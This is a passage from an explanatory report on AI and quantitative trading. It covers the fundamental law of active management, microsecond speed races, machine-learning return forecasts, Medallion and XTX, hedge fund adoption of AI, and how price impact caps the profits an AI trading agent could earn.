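Some automated traders have earned large profits for decades. They differ from the agents in public contests by making thousands of trades with a tiny edge in each, instead of a few large bets. Renaissance Technologies runs hedge funds (private funds that can borrow and bet on falling prices). Its former co-head, Robert Mercer, described the firm as "right 50.75 percent of the time", as quoted in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

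### Why a tiny edge can be enough

The fundamental law of active management, a formula from 1989, shows how such a small edge can produce steady profits. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it in words that amount to

$$\mathrm{IR} = \mathrm{IC} \times \sqrt{\mathrm{BR}}$$

The information ratio (IR) is a portfolio's average excess return over its benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. IC is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and BR is the number of independent bets per year.

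The square root appears because good and bad luck partly cancel over many bets. If one bet has an expected gain of 0.02 and a typical swing of 1, then 100 independent bets have an expected gain of 2 but a typical swing of only 10. The ratio of gain to swing rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

Suppose a machine forecasts the returns of 50 stocks on each of 250 trading days, making 12,500 bets a year, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the outcomes. Its information ratio is 0.02 × √12,500, or about 2.2. If its results follow a bell curve, it will trail its benchmark in about one year in 80. A person with the same skill who makes 50 bets a year has a ratio of 0.14 and will trail in 44% of years. To match the machine, the person would need a correlation of 0.32. For up-or-down bets, that means being right 66% of the time instead of 51%.

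The number of independent bets is usually much smaller than the number of trades. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies a model that ranks shares. The model's roughly 7,400 overlapping holdings amount to only about 84 independent positions, so using 7,400 in the formula would make the information ratio more than nine times too high. Similarly, many of the holdings in Chen and Pu's portfolio were largely one bet on data centres.

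Skill also varies over time. A model that works in calm markets may fail in a crash, when many of its forecasts are wrong together. *The generalized fundamental law of active management* allows for this:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(1-\mu^2-\sigma^2)/N + \sigma^2}}$$

Here μ is the average correlation, σ is how much it varies from one period to the next, and N is the number of shares forecast in each period. If the correlation averages 0.02 and varies by 0.1 from day to day, forecasting 50 shares a day gives a yearly ratio of 1.8, compared with 2.2 under the simple law. Forecasting 500 shares a day raises the ratio to 2.9, compared with 7.1 under the simple law.

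Language models make it cheap to research many companies. At the prices in *Investor's Last Exam*, 12,500 research assignments would cost about $4,500 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $114,000 with GPT-6 Astra. But more bets help only if the forecasts have some skill. Even a correlation of 0.003, too small to show up in Chen and Pu's rounded figure, would give a ratio of 1.5 over 250,000 independent bets a year. A thousand American shares provide far fewer independent bets than that, because they tend to rise and fall together.

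### Races that last microseconds

Some trading profits depend almost entirely on speed. Suppose a firm is offering to sell shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 for $600.00 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, so each share is now worth $600.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so if a rival's order arrives first, that rival gains five cents a share. The rivals don't need private information, because the futures price is public.

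Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using the London Stock Exchange's records of every message to and from traders in the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Earlier researchers lacked such records, which include the losers' orders. Ordinary market data omit these orders because they arrive too late to have any effect. Among the 100 largest companies, the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

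The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winning trade was losing money one second later. But the races added up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from the British data to estimate that races are worth $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race.

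This money has to cover the firms' spending on speed, such as microwave links and computers next to the exchange. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the competition for speed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy speed because its rivals do.

A language model is far too slow to compete, because the typical winning margin is at most 10 microseconds, or one hundred-thousandth of a second. The London data are old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, still arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for this, though CME's public data leave out the failed orders that would confirm it.

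Public price feeds are also slow. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites measurements from 2015 and 2016 in which the combined feed for American shares showed a price change about 1,128 microseconds after it happened. Firms that bought data directly from the exchanges saw it within tens of microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster, but it still adds a delay.

An agent could instead write a fast trading program to make the decisions. The program would still need a computer at the exchange and a direct data feed, and it would compete with the few firms that already win most races. It would also probably use a much smaller model. *TradeFM* (2026) reports that models of order flow usually have fewer than 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and one well-known example has 60,000.

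### Forecasting returns from numbers

Machines that hold shares for days or months don't need to be faster than their rivals. They forecast each share's return from numbers such as past prices, company size and accounting ratios. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compared many forecasting methods on nearly 30,000 shares, using more than 900 signals and data from 1957 to 2016. Ordinary regression on all the signals gave useless forecasts, with a strongly negative R², because it had to estimate too many numbers from noisy data. Decision trees and neural networks did best, with a monthly R² between 0.33% and 0.40%, compared with 0.16% for a simple regression on company size, price relative to book value and momentum.

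An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06. Forecasts that weak are nearly useless for trading a single share but valuable across thousands. Gu and colleagues simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest neural-network forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest. Before trading costs, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 with equal money in each share, but 1.35 with more money in larger companies. Much of the profit therefore came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

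In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker tested how much of this profit would survive in practice. They found that deep-learning models earned much of their profit from shares that are hard to trade. According to finews.asia, risk-adjusted returns fell by 62% when the researchers left out the smallest companies, by 68% without companies that had no credit rating, and by 80% without companies in distress. Trading costs reduced profits further, and Cheng said that an average investor would struggle to earn meaningful alpha after paying them. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reports that even with these restrictions, simply buying the shares that the models favoured was profitable and limited losses in bad markets.

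Costs are still decisive for newer models. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) looks for past price charts that resemble today's and trades every week on the resulting forecasts. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) gives price charts to a neural network. Both buy the shares with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest:

| Study | Portfolio | Cost per trade (basis points) | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
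|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Price Charts Rhyme* | Equal amounts in each share | 10–20 | 6.37 | 4.12 |
| *When Price Charts Rhyme* | More in larger companies | 10–20 | 2.38 | 0.01 |
| *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* | Equal amounts in each share | 5 | 3.37 | 2.48 |
| *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* | Equal amounts in each share | 10 | 3.37 | 1.59 |
| *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* | Equal amounts in each share | 15 | 3.37 | 0.69 |

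Trading costs took the first model's entire profit in the stocks of larger companies. The second model lost about 10 percentage points of return a year for every 5 basis points of cost, so it must have traded about 200 times its capital each year. Forecasts that would make a good business for a firm paying 5 basis points would therefore make a poor one for a customer paying 15.

Some models still perform well after trading costs. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) reports an alpha of 10% to 11% a year for 2022 to 2024, and its strategy would have stayed profitable at ten times the realistic costs. *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026) tests a strategy that buys shares but never bets against them. Its Sharpe ratio after costs was between 1.08 and 1.14, compared with 0.73 for holding all the shares in proportion to company size. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*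 (2026) found that a newer design of neural network still outperformed ordinary ones when each trade cost 50 basis points.

Other papers found little or no benefit. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tested eleven models that traded daily, and ten lost money even before costs. A model in *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.52 for holding equal amounts of every future. All of these results come from backtests, so the best of them may be partly due to the choice of model or period.

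### Medallion and XTX

Renaissance's Medallion fund probably has the best long-term record of any fund. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) puts its average annual return since March 1988 at 66.1% before fees and 39.9% after. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* says that only a few facts about the fund have become public.

According to Fortune (2024), the fees eventually reached 5% of assets and 44% of profits. At those rates, a return of 66.1% would leave investors with about 34%. The reported 39.9% is higher partly because fees were lower in the early years.

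Fin24 (2016) reports that Medallion gained 8.8% in 1988 and lost 4.1% in 1989. It then switched entirely to shorter-term trading and made 56% after fees in 1990. Shorter trades allow more bets a year, so the fundamental law may explain part of the improvement. By 2016 Medallion ran dozens of strategies as one system with several million lines of code. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* reports that competitors attribute its success partly to its powerful computers and better data.

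Medallion has stayed small on purpose because its founder, Jim Simons, believed its algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. Fortune reports that he stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out profits every year. Faster Than Normal's *The Number That Shouldn't Exist* puts the limit at roughly $10 billion.

The Medallion fund pays out its profits, so investors could not leave them in the fund to compound at these rates. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) cites an average return of 71.8% a year before fees from 1994 to 2014. At that rate, $100 million would have grown to about $5 trillion in 20 years if the profits had stayed in the fund. With profits paid out, a 66% return on $10 billion produces $6.6 billion a year, rather than an amount that grows each year.

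British company accounts give a clearer view of XTX Markets, a trading firm in London. The firm uses machine learning to forecast prices for more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments, and it is building a large data centre in Finland. According to Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, its three main companies made £1.71 billion after tax in 2025. Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets' Alex Gerko Earns £682 Million as Profits Jump 54%* reports that the founder and 30 traders shared £1.28 billion in 2024.

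XTX is also a market maker, so not all of its revenue comes from good forecasts. But speed races alone could hardly explain revenue this large. eFinancialCareers converts the 2025 revenue to $5.21 billion, slightly more than Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for all the speed races in the world's stock markets.

### Hedge funds run by AI

Medallion and XTX are famous because they succeeded, so their results are poor evidence of how a typical AI fund performs. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, looked for AI users among 7,896 American hedge funds. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its own description mentioned using AI for forecasts or trading signals, so they could have missed secretive funds that use AI heavily.

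Before 2017, AI-driven hedge funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or 6 percentage points a year, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). In later years, their lead was not distinguishable from zero. Even early adopters of AI lost their advantage. Grossman and Stiglitz's model would predict this if competitors had acquired similar tools.

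Chen and colleagues also compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same company. The AI-driven funds did better by about 0.35 points a month. This makes it less likely that they did well merely because better companies ran them, although a company might still give its AI fund the best staff.

These results are only indirect evidence about picking shares. Most of the AI-driven funds traded across several kinds of market, and together they managed only about $12 billion in assets in 2024. Their AI was mostly machine learning that predicts prices, since the period studied began long before ChatGPT.

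### Hedge funds that adopted ChatGPT

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and September 2024. Funds rarely disclose whether they use ChatGPT, so the researchers inferred it from the funds' trades. They asked ChatGPT 14 questions about each public company's earnings call, such as how the company expected its revenue to change. They then measured how much better they could explain a fund's trades by adding these answers to ordinary financial data. By this measure, 21% of the funds used generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 of the funds gave almost the same figures.

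Funds that seemed to rely more on the technology earned higher returns once it was available. The researchers found no such relationship before then. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with an extra 2% to 4% a year after adjusting for risk. Large, old and active fund companies gained the most, while small, young and less active ones had no significant gains. The relationship was also much stronger at funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT was released.

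The researchers calculated these returns from the shares that each company reported holding at the end of a quarter. They are not the returns that the funds' clients received, because the calculation leaves out fees, trading costs, bets on falling prices and anything the fund bought and sold within the quarter.

The study also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the higher returns, because the funds chose whether to use it. Funds with better analysts may have adopted it sooner and picked better shares anyway. Sheng and colleagues tried to test causation using ChatGPT's outages, since the benefit should shrink when the tool is unavailable. It did shrink for raw returns and after adjusting for beta, but the effect was no longer significant when they also adjusted for investment styles. About 80% of the surveyed funds said outages had no noticeable effect on their work. HKU Business School's *Generative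 AI and Asset Management* summarises an earlier draft, which put the gain at 3% to 5% and relied on the outages to support causation. The later version describes the outage evidence as weak.

The measure of reliance is also flawed because it ignores direction, as Goyal (2025) points out in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a set of comments on the study. A fund that did the opposite of what ChatGPT's answers suggested would count as relying on ChatGPT.

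Goyal also warns that a high score may be noise, because adding variables to a regression always raises its R². For a fund that traded 50 stocks, 14 random variables would raise R² by almost 0.29 on average if nothing else explained its trades. The average score in the study was 0.26. The measure may therefore partly identify funds with few holdings, which could have done well after 2022 for other reasons. However, Sheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared clear early adopters with the other funds, and Goyal believes the central finding despite these criticisms.

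The most reasonable reading is that ChatGPT probably helped some well-equipped funds, by an amount that the study cannot measure reliably.

### What an agent would gain inside a trading firm

Jim Moran's view, that the agents in public contests would do better inside a large hedge fund, is plausible because such firms have several things that the open web does not supply:

- **Data.** Besides licensed data, firms have private records of their own trades.
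- **Connections.** Their computers sit next to the exchanges.
- **Cheap trading.** They pay less per trade and can split large orders to avoid moving the price.
- **Borrowed capital.** A strategy with an information ratio of 2.2 and a volatility of 3% leads its benchmark by only 6.6% a year. Holding three times as much raises this to almost 20% before interest, with a volatility of 9%.
- **Risk control.** Their order software can enforce limits on the size of positions.
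- **Unpublished methods.** Staff know which signals have worked and which have failed, and competitors cannot read about them.

The evidence is strongest that professional trading machines rely on low trading costs. In *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, lowering costs from 15 to 5 basis points raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.69 to 2.48 without any improvement in the forecasts. Skilled staff also seem to matter, since over 70% of the hedge funds that Sheng and colleagues surveyed said that fitting generative AI into their work was at least moderately challenging.

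Low trading costs cannot make an agent profitable if its forecasts have no value. DXRG's second group of agents would have lost money even without fees. Better risk control would have prevented some of that loss, and private data might have improved the forecasts, but no one has published a test of the same agent with and without a trading firm's resources.

Renaissance's funds show that a firm's resources do not guarantee a profit. Medallion, which managed about $9 billion in 2009, gained 41% after fees that year. The same year, RIEF, a Renaissance fund for outside investors, lost money for the third year in a row, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010).

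## How price impact limits the size of trading profits

In an online forum discussion about advanced AI, one participant suggested that a good artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most intellectual work) could make 2% a day on the stock market by combining many sources of information and anticipating what other traders were about to do. At that rate, an account would grow about 141-fold in a year of 250 trading days. A stake of $10,000 would become about $1.4 million after one year, $200 million after two and $28 billion after three. After about 1,020 trading days, or a little over four years, it would exceed the $5.64 trillion that all hedge funds together managed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026).

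To earn 2% a day, such an AI would need unusually accurate forecasts. Suppose that each day it holds, without leverage, the 20 shares with the highest forecast returns out of 1,000, and that each share's daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3%. Its forecasts would need a correlation of about 0.28 with the next day's returns. The best monthly forecasts in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's comparison of machine-learning methods had a correlation of roughly 0.06 with actual returns.

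Even an AI with such forecasts could not keep growing its account at this rate, because of price impact, the change in price caused by a trader's own orders. Only a limited number of shares are for sale at the current price, so a buyer who wants more has to pay more for the rest. Other traders who notice the buying also raise their prices. The effect is negligible for a $10,000 account but grows with the size of the account.

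### What a perfect forecast is worth

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how much a trader can earn from knowing exactly what a share is worth. In the model, one informed trader knows the share's true value $v$, while everyone else knows only that it has mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. Noise traders buy or sell a random number of shares, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. Market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell whether a large purchase comes from the informed trader or from noise traders.

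Market makers raise the price when total orders are to buy and lower it when they are to sell. If the price moves by $\lambda$ dollars for each share ordered, an informed trader who buys $x$ shares expects a profit of

$$(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$$

Each extra share adds to the position but makes all the others more expensive. The profit is highest at

$$x = \frac{v - p_0}{2\lambda}$$

which moves the price half of the way to the true value.

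The market makers set $\lambda$ so that they break even. If they set it too low, they lose money to the informed trader. If they set it too high, a competitor offers better prices. In Kyle's model they break even when the informed trader's typical order is exactly as large as the noise traders' typical order, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}, \qquad \text{expected profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

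Suppose noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares and the share's value has a standard deviation of $2. Then every 10,000 shares ordered move the price by 10 cents, and the informed trader's expected profit is ½ × 2 × 100,000 = $100,000. On a day when the share is worth $2 more than its price, the trader buys 100,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 on average, and keeps the other dollar on each share. Buying 50,000 shares would earn only $75,000, and buying 200,000 would earn nothing because the price would rise by the full $2.

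The $100,000 goes to a trader who already knows the value perfectly, so more intelligence could not increase it. For a trader with a less accurate forecast, the expected profit is proportional to the forecast's correlation with the true value. With a correlation of 0.1, the trader would expect $10,000. Better forecasts can therefore multiply that trader's profit by ten at most. Any further increase has to come from more noise trading or from shares whose value is more uncertain. Doubling the noise traders' orders doubles the profit, because the informed trader can hide a larger order among them.

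Kyle showed that this is the only equilibrium in which traders and market makers follow straight-line rules. *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that it is the only equilibrium of any kind. The paper also proves that noise traders lose at most ½σ<sub>v</sub>σ<sub>u</sub> on average, whatever strategy the informed trader uses, as long as market makers know the strategy and set prices accordingly.

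That condition matters for a new kind of trader such as an AI, because if market makers did not suspect how much it knew, they would set $\lambda$ too low. With $\lambda$ at half its proper level, the AI's expected profit in the example would double to $200,000, partly at the market makers' expense. The market makers would notice their losses and adjust, so the extra profit would probably be temporary.

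The informed trader can also earn more by spreading out purchases. In a version of the model with continuous trading, the trader buys a little at a time and pays lower prices for the earlier shares. This exactly doubles the expected profit, again to $200,000, but the price reaches the true value by the end of trading, so no further profit is possible.

### The square-root law

Kyle's model explains why there is a limit, but nobody can observe how much of real trading is noise. Its price impact is also a straight line, so an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. Measurements of large orders show a different pattern, known as the square-root law:

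$$I = Y\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here $I$ is the percentage by which an order of size $Q$ has moved the price by the time the order is complete, $V$ is the total amount of the share traded in a day, and $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility. $Y$ is a constant near 1. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and $Q$ is their combined size.

The average cost is lower than the final impact because the trader buys the first shares before the price has moved far. If the price follows the square-root curve during the order, the average cost per dollar is two-thirds of the final impact. For a share with a volatility of 2% a day and a daily volume of $365 million, with $Y$ equal to 1, the costs are:

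| Order | Share of daily volume | Final impact (basis points) | Average cost (basis points) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36,500 | 0.01% | 2 | 1.3 | $5 |
| $365,000 | 0.1% | 6.3 | 4.2 | $154 |
| $3.65 million | 1% | 20 | 13.3 | $4,900 |
| $36.5 million | 10% | 63 | 42 | $154,000 |

Price impact costs about 32 times as much in total for an order ten times as large. A fund trading tens of millions of dollars has to account for this cost, which a person trading $10,000 can ignore.

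The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Japan. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let the researchers follow each trader. Earlier studies mostly relied on the orders of a few hedge funds, which may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size separately for every frequently traded share. An exponent of 0.5 means a square root, and 1 means a straight line. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071.

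A simulated market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5 also gave an average estimate of 0.489, with nearly as much variation between shares, so the small differences between real shares are mostly measurement error. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders gave about the same exponent, so an AI seems unlikely to escape the square-root law by having an unusual strategy.

American evidence is thinner. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) studied Apple's shares using public records, which do not show who placed each order. Vasaikar treated runs of trading in one direction as single large orders and found 1,012 of them in 20 days. A square-root curve fitted their average impact much better than a straight line, though the comparison seems to rest on averages for only four size groups. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32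 to 0.66.

Researchers agree less about the constant. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 when they grouped orders by stock and 1.50 when they grouped them by trader. Vasaikar found 0.69 for Apple, or about 0.34 after a correction for runs that mix several traders' orders. A reasonable middle value is 1, but the constant for a particular trader could be half or double that.

Trading more slowly does not seem to reduce the impact. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The first takes ten times as long, but both move the price by about the same amount. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) likewise treats impact in Tokyo as independent of how long an order takes.

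The cause of the law is still disputed, and it matters for an agent that might try to disguise its orders. One theory is that impact follows a square root because other traders learn to recognise the pattern of a trader's orders. If so, an agent that hid its orders well and traded slowly might avoid part of the cost. Bouchaud and his colleagues at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management doubt this theory because it requires other traders to work out who is behind anonymous trades. It also predicts that an isolated order would not follow the law, which does not seem to match their firm's data. They think the square root more likely comes from a mechanical cause, the need for purchases and sales to balance, in which case disguise would help little.

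### How much money Chen and Pu's strategy could manage

The law makes it possible to estimate a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can manage before price impact consumes its alpha. Chen and Pu's live test of nightly web searches is a useful example because it had an unusually high alpha. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The 20 highest-rated shares have a true alpha of 18.4 basis points a day before costs, however much money the agent invests.
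- The agent holds equal amounts of all 20 and replaces 57.4% of them each day, so it sells 57.4% of the portfolio and buys the same amount.
- Each share has a volatility of 2% a day and a daily volume of $365 million, the median for the companies in the test.
- The constant in the square-root law is 1, and the average cost is two-thirds of the final impact.
- The impact of a purchase has faded by the time the agent sells.
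- The agent pays nothing for research or for the gap between buying and selling prices, and never adjusts the size of the positions it keeps.
- A year has 250 trading days.

With capital $A$, each order is worth $A/20$, and the return left after price impact is

$$\alpha - 2 \times 0.574 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{A}{20V}}$$

per day. The first 2 appears because the agent pays for both the sale and the purchase. The results for different amounts of capital are:

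| Capital | Cost of price impact (basis points a day) | Alpha left (basis points a day) | Profit from alpha per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.8 | 16.6 | $0.4 million |
| $10 million | 5.7 | 12.7 | $3.2 million |
| $47 million | 12.3 | 6.1 | $7.2 million |
| $80 million | 16.0 | 2.4 | $4.8 million |
| $105 million | 18.4 | 0.0 | None |

Price impact cancels all of the alpha when the strategy reaches about $105 million. The strategy is most profitable at four-ninths of that size, about $47 million, where price impact cancels two-thirds of the alpha. At that size it earns about $7 million a year more than its exposure to the market and to investment styles would bring. That is a lot of money for one person but very little for a large fund.

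Daily volume of $365 million is too low for many of the shares the model actually chose, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. If every share had a daily volume of $5 billion, the most profitable size would be about $640 million and the profit about $100 million a year. The other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Assumption changed | Alpha gone at | Most profitable size | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
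| None | $105 million | $47 million | $7.2 million |
| Daily volume of $5 billion per share | $1.4 billion | $640 million | $98 million |
| Alpha of 9.2 basis points a day | $26 million | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| Constant of 0.34 | $910 million | $410 million | $62 million |
| Constant of 1.5 | $47 million | $21 million | $3.2 million |

The best possible profit is proportional to the cube of alpha, because a higher alpha earns more on every dollar and also lets the agent invest more dollars before price impact outweighs the gain from adding more. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to errors in alpha. Across the 95% interval for Chen and Pu's alpha, the best yearly profit ranges from about $60,000 to $42 million. If the true alpha is about half of the reported figure, as the mismatch in their regression suggests, the profit is $0.9 million a year, less than the roughly $2.3 million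 that nightly research with GPT-6 Astra would cost.

The profit estimate omits the gap between buying and selling prices, which at about 2 basis points a day would be enough to cut the best profit from $7.2 million to about $5 million. Chen and Pu measured returns from one opening auction to the next, while the law uses a whole day's volume. An agent that spread its orders over the day would miss part of the next day's gain, and one that put them all into the opening auction might move the price more than the law predicts.

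### What price impact does to 2% a day

The same method shows what would happen to the account in the forum claim. Assume that the AI earns 2% a day before costs from 20 equal positions, replaces all of them every day, and trades shares with the same volume and volatility as before:

| Trading days | Account without price impact | Account with price impact |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
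| 500 | $200 million | $135 million |
| 750 | $28 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1,000 | $4 trillion | $3.9 billion |

Price impact hardly matters in the first year, but by the third it is the main limit on growth. The account stops growing at about $4.1 billion, where the cost of trading equals the gain from the forecasts. The owner would do better to hold the account at about $1.8 billion and withdraw the profits, about $3 billion a year. These figures are rough because once the account exceeds $730 million, each order is more than 10% of the share's daily volume, and researchers have mostly observed the square-root law for smaller orders.

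An AI that could make 2% a day would still be extremely profitable. In shares with a daily volume of $5 billion, its most profitable trade size would be about $25 billion and its yearly profit about $42 billion. Price impact turns exponential growth into a roughly constant income, which depends on how good the forecasts are. No public test has found an AI agent with forecasts anywhere near this good.

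### Ways round the limit

Holding shares for longer raises the limit on profit most, because the agent places fewer orders. Spreading each order over more time saves little. If turnover halves and alpha stays the same, the maximum profit quadruples. Chen and Pu's weekly ratings had almost the same alpha as the daily ones, about 17 basis points. If the agent replaces all 20 stocks once a week, an average turnover of 20% a day, the most profitable portfolio size rises to about $330 million and the profit to about $47 million a year.

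For the monthly ratings, whose alpha was similar, the same calculation gives a portfolio of almost $6 billion and a profit of about $800 million a year. The profit figure is misleading because a single position would be worth 80% of the share's daily volume, and because it assumes that an alpha measured over a few months is real and lasts for years. Still, traders can clearly invest far more money with a slow strategy than with a fast one that has the same alpha.

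Spreading the money over more stocks helps a little, even though Chen and Pu's alpha was lower for larger groups of stocks. If turnover stayed the same, the maximum yearly profit would be about $11 million with 50 stocks and $9.5 million with 100. Beyond some point, the loss from weaker forecasts is larger than the savings from the lower price impact of smaller orders.

Profit grows in proportion to the number of markets the agent trades in, if the markets are equally large and it forecasts equally well in each. Trading in ten markets like the one in the example would earn $72 million a year instead of $7.2 million. But many foreign markets have much lower trading volumes than the American one, and the agent may find less to read about their companies.

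Independent strategies add up in the same way. It would take about 130 strategies earning $98 million each to match the $12.7 billion that the hedge fund firm D.E. Shaw made for its investors in 2025. AI might have its greatest advantage here, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model but cannot easily hire thousands of good analysts. But strategies based on the same model and the same web pages will often choose the same shares. Two strategies that each buy $2 million of a share have the impact of one $4 million order. If one buys while the other sells, the firm can match the two orders internally and avoid the cost of trading both in the market.

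Leverage lets a small account reach the most profitable trade size sooner, but it doesn't raise the limit on profits, because an order paid for with borrowed money moves the price as much as an order of the same size paid for with cash.

Derivatives have a similar effect. An agent could control a large position with little money by buying call options, which give it the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. But the firm that sells the options usually protects itself by buying some of the shares, so the stock market still receives much of the demand. Derivatives add more when they open a separate source of profit. Options and futures markets have their own noise traders, such as the millions of individuals in India who lose money on derivatives. Index futures also have very high volumes, but to profit from them an agent has to forecast the whole market, which is a different skill from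 picking shares.

### The profits of all hedge funds

The yearly gains of hedge funds give a rough idea of how much skilled trading can earn. LCH Investments, a firm that invested in hedge funds, estimates that all hedge funds together made a record $543 billion for their investors in 2025, after fees, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*. The 20 managers with the largest all-time gains made $115.8 billion of this, or 21%. The London firm TCI made the most, $18.9 billion, a one-year record for any manager.

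| Trader | Profit per year |
|---|---|
| Chen and Pu's strategy, $365 million daily volume per share | $7 million |
| Chen and Pu's strategy, $5 billion daily volume per share | $100 million |
| AI earning 2% a day before costs, $365 million daily volume per share | $3 billion |
| Citadel, 2025 | $7.4 billion |
| D.E. Shaw, 2025 | $12.7 billion |
| Bridgewater, 2025 | $15.6 billion |
| TCI, 2025 | $18.9 billion |
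| All hedge funds, 2025 | $543 billion |

The figures for individual firms come from Institutional Investor. They are total gains, while the first two rows count only alpha, so the comparison overstates the hedge funds' relative performance.

Much of the $543 billion did not come from skill. The total for 2024 was $289 billion, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn Close To $100 Billion In Profits*, and managers are very unlikely to have become almost twice as skilled in a year. LCH attributes the 2025 record partly to rising share and bond markets and to the large amount of money that funds managed. Hedge funds had about $5.2 trillion in early 2026, which at 4% a year would earn roughly $200 billion in interest without any skill.

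Hedge fund gains also vary widely within a year. *Largest quarterly asset gain in hedge fund history lifts industry to $5.6tn* (Knab, 2026) reports a record gain of $364 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and *Hedge funds on track for another stellar year on AI boom* (Sen, 2026) links the strong first half to the AI boom. Hedgeweek reports that the funds lost money in the third quarter.

In other ways, $543 billion understates the total profits from skilled trading. It leaves out the fees hedge funds charge. Reuters reports LCH's estimate that these have come to almost $2 trillion since 1969, about as much as investors had gained after fees by the end of 2024. It also leaves out the profits of firms such as XTX that trade with their own money. But it includes profits from bonds, currencies and commodities, so the part available to an agent that only picks shares is smaller. Skill in share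 trading is probably worth tens or low hundreds of billions of dollars a year in total, though no source measures this directly.

The most successful managers act as if this limit is real. Most of the top 20 restricted new money or returned capital to investors in 2025, according to Hedge Fund Alpha, and Renaissance has long kept its Medallion fund small. *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026) reports that Citadel, which managed about $78 billion in November 2026, expects to pay out about half of its investors' profits for the year. Citadel had already returned about $33 billion between 2017 and 2025.

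## What happens when many traders use similar AI

An AI agent on the open web has rivals that can read the same pages and rent the same models. Suppose 100 agents each buy $365,000 of the same stock, which has a daily volume of $365 million and a volatility of 2% a day. Their orders total $36.5 million. Under the square-root law, the average cost of buying rises from about 4 basis points for one agent alone to 42 for all 100, more than twice the daily alpha in Chen and Pu's live test. Rivals can also eliminate the profit from the information, because their trades put it into the price.

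### Why the next upgrade is worth less

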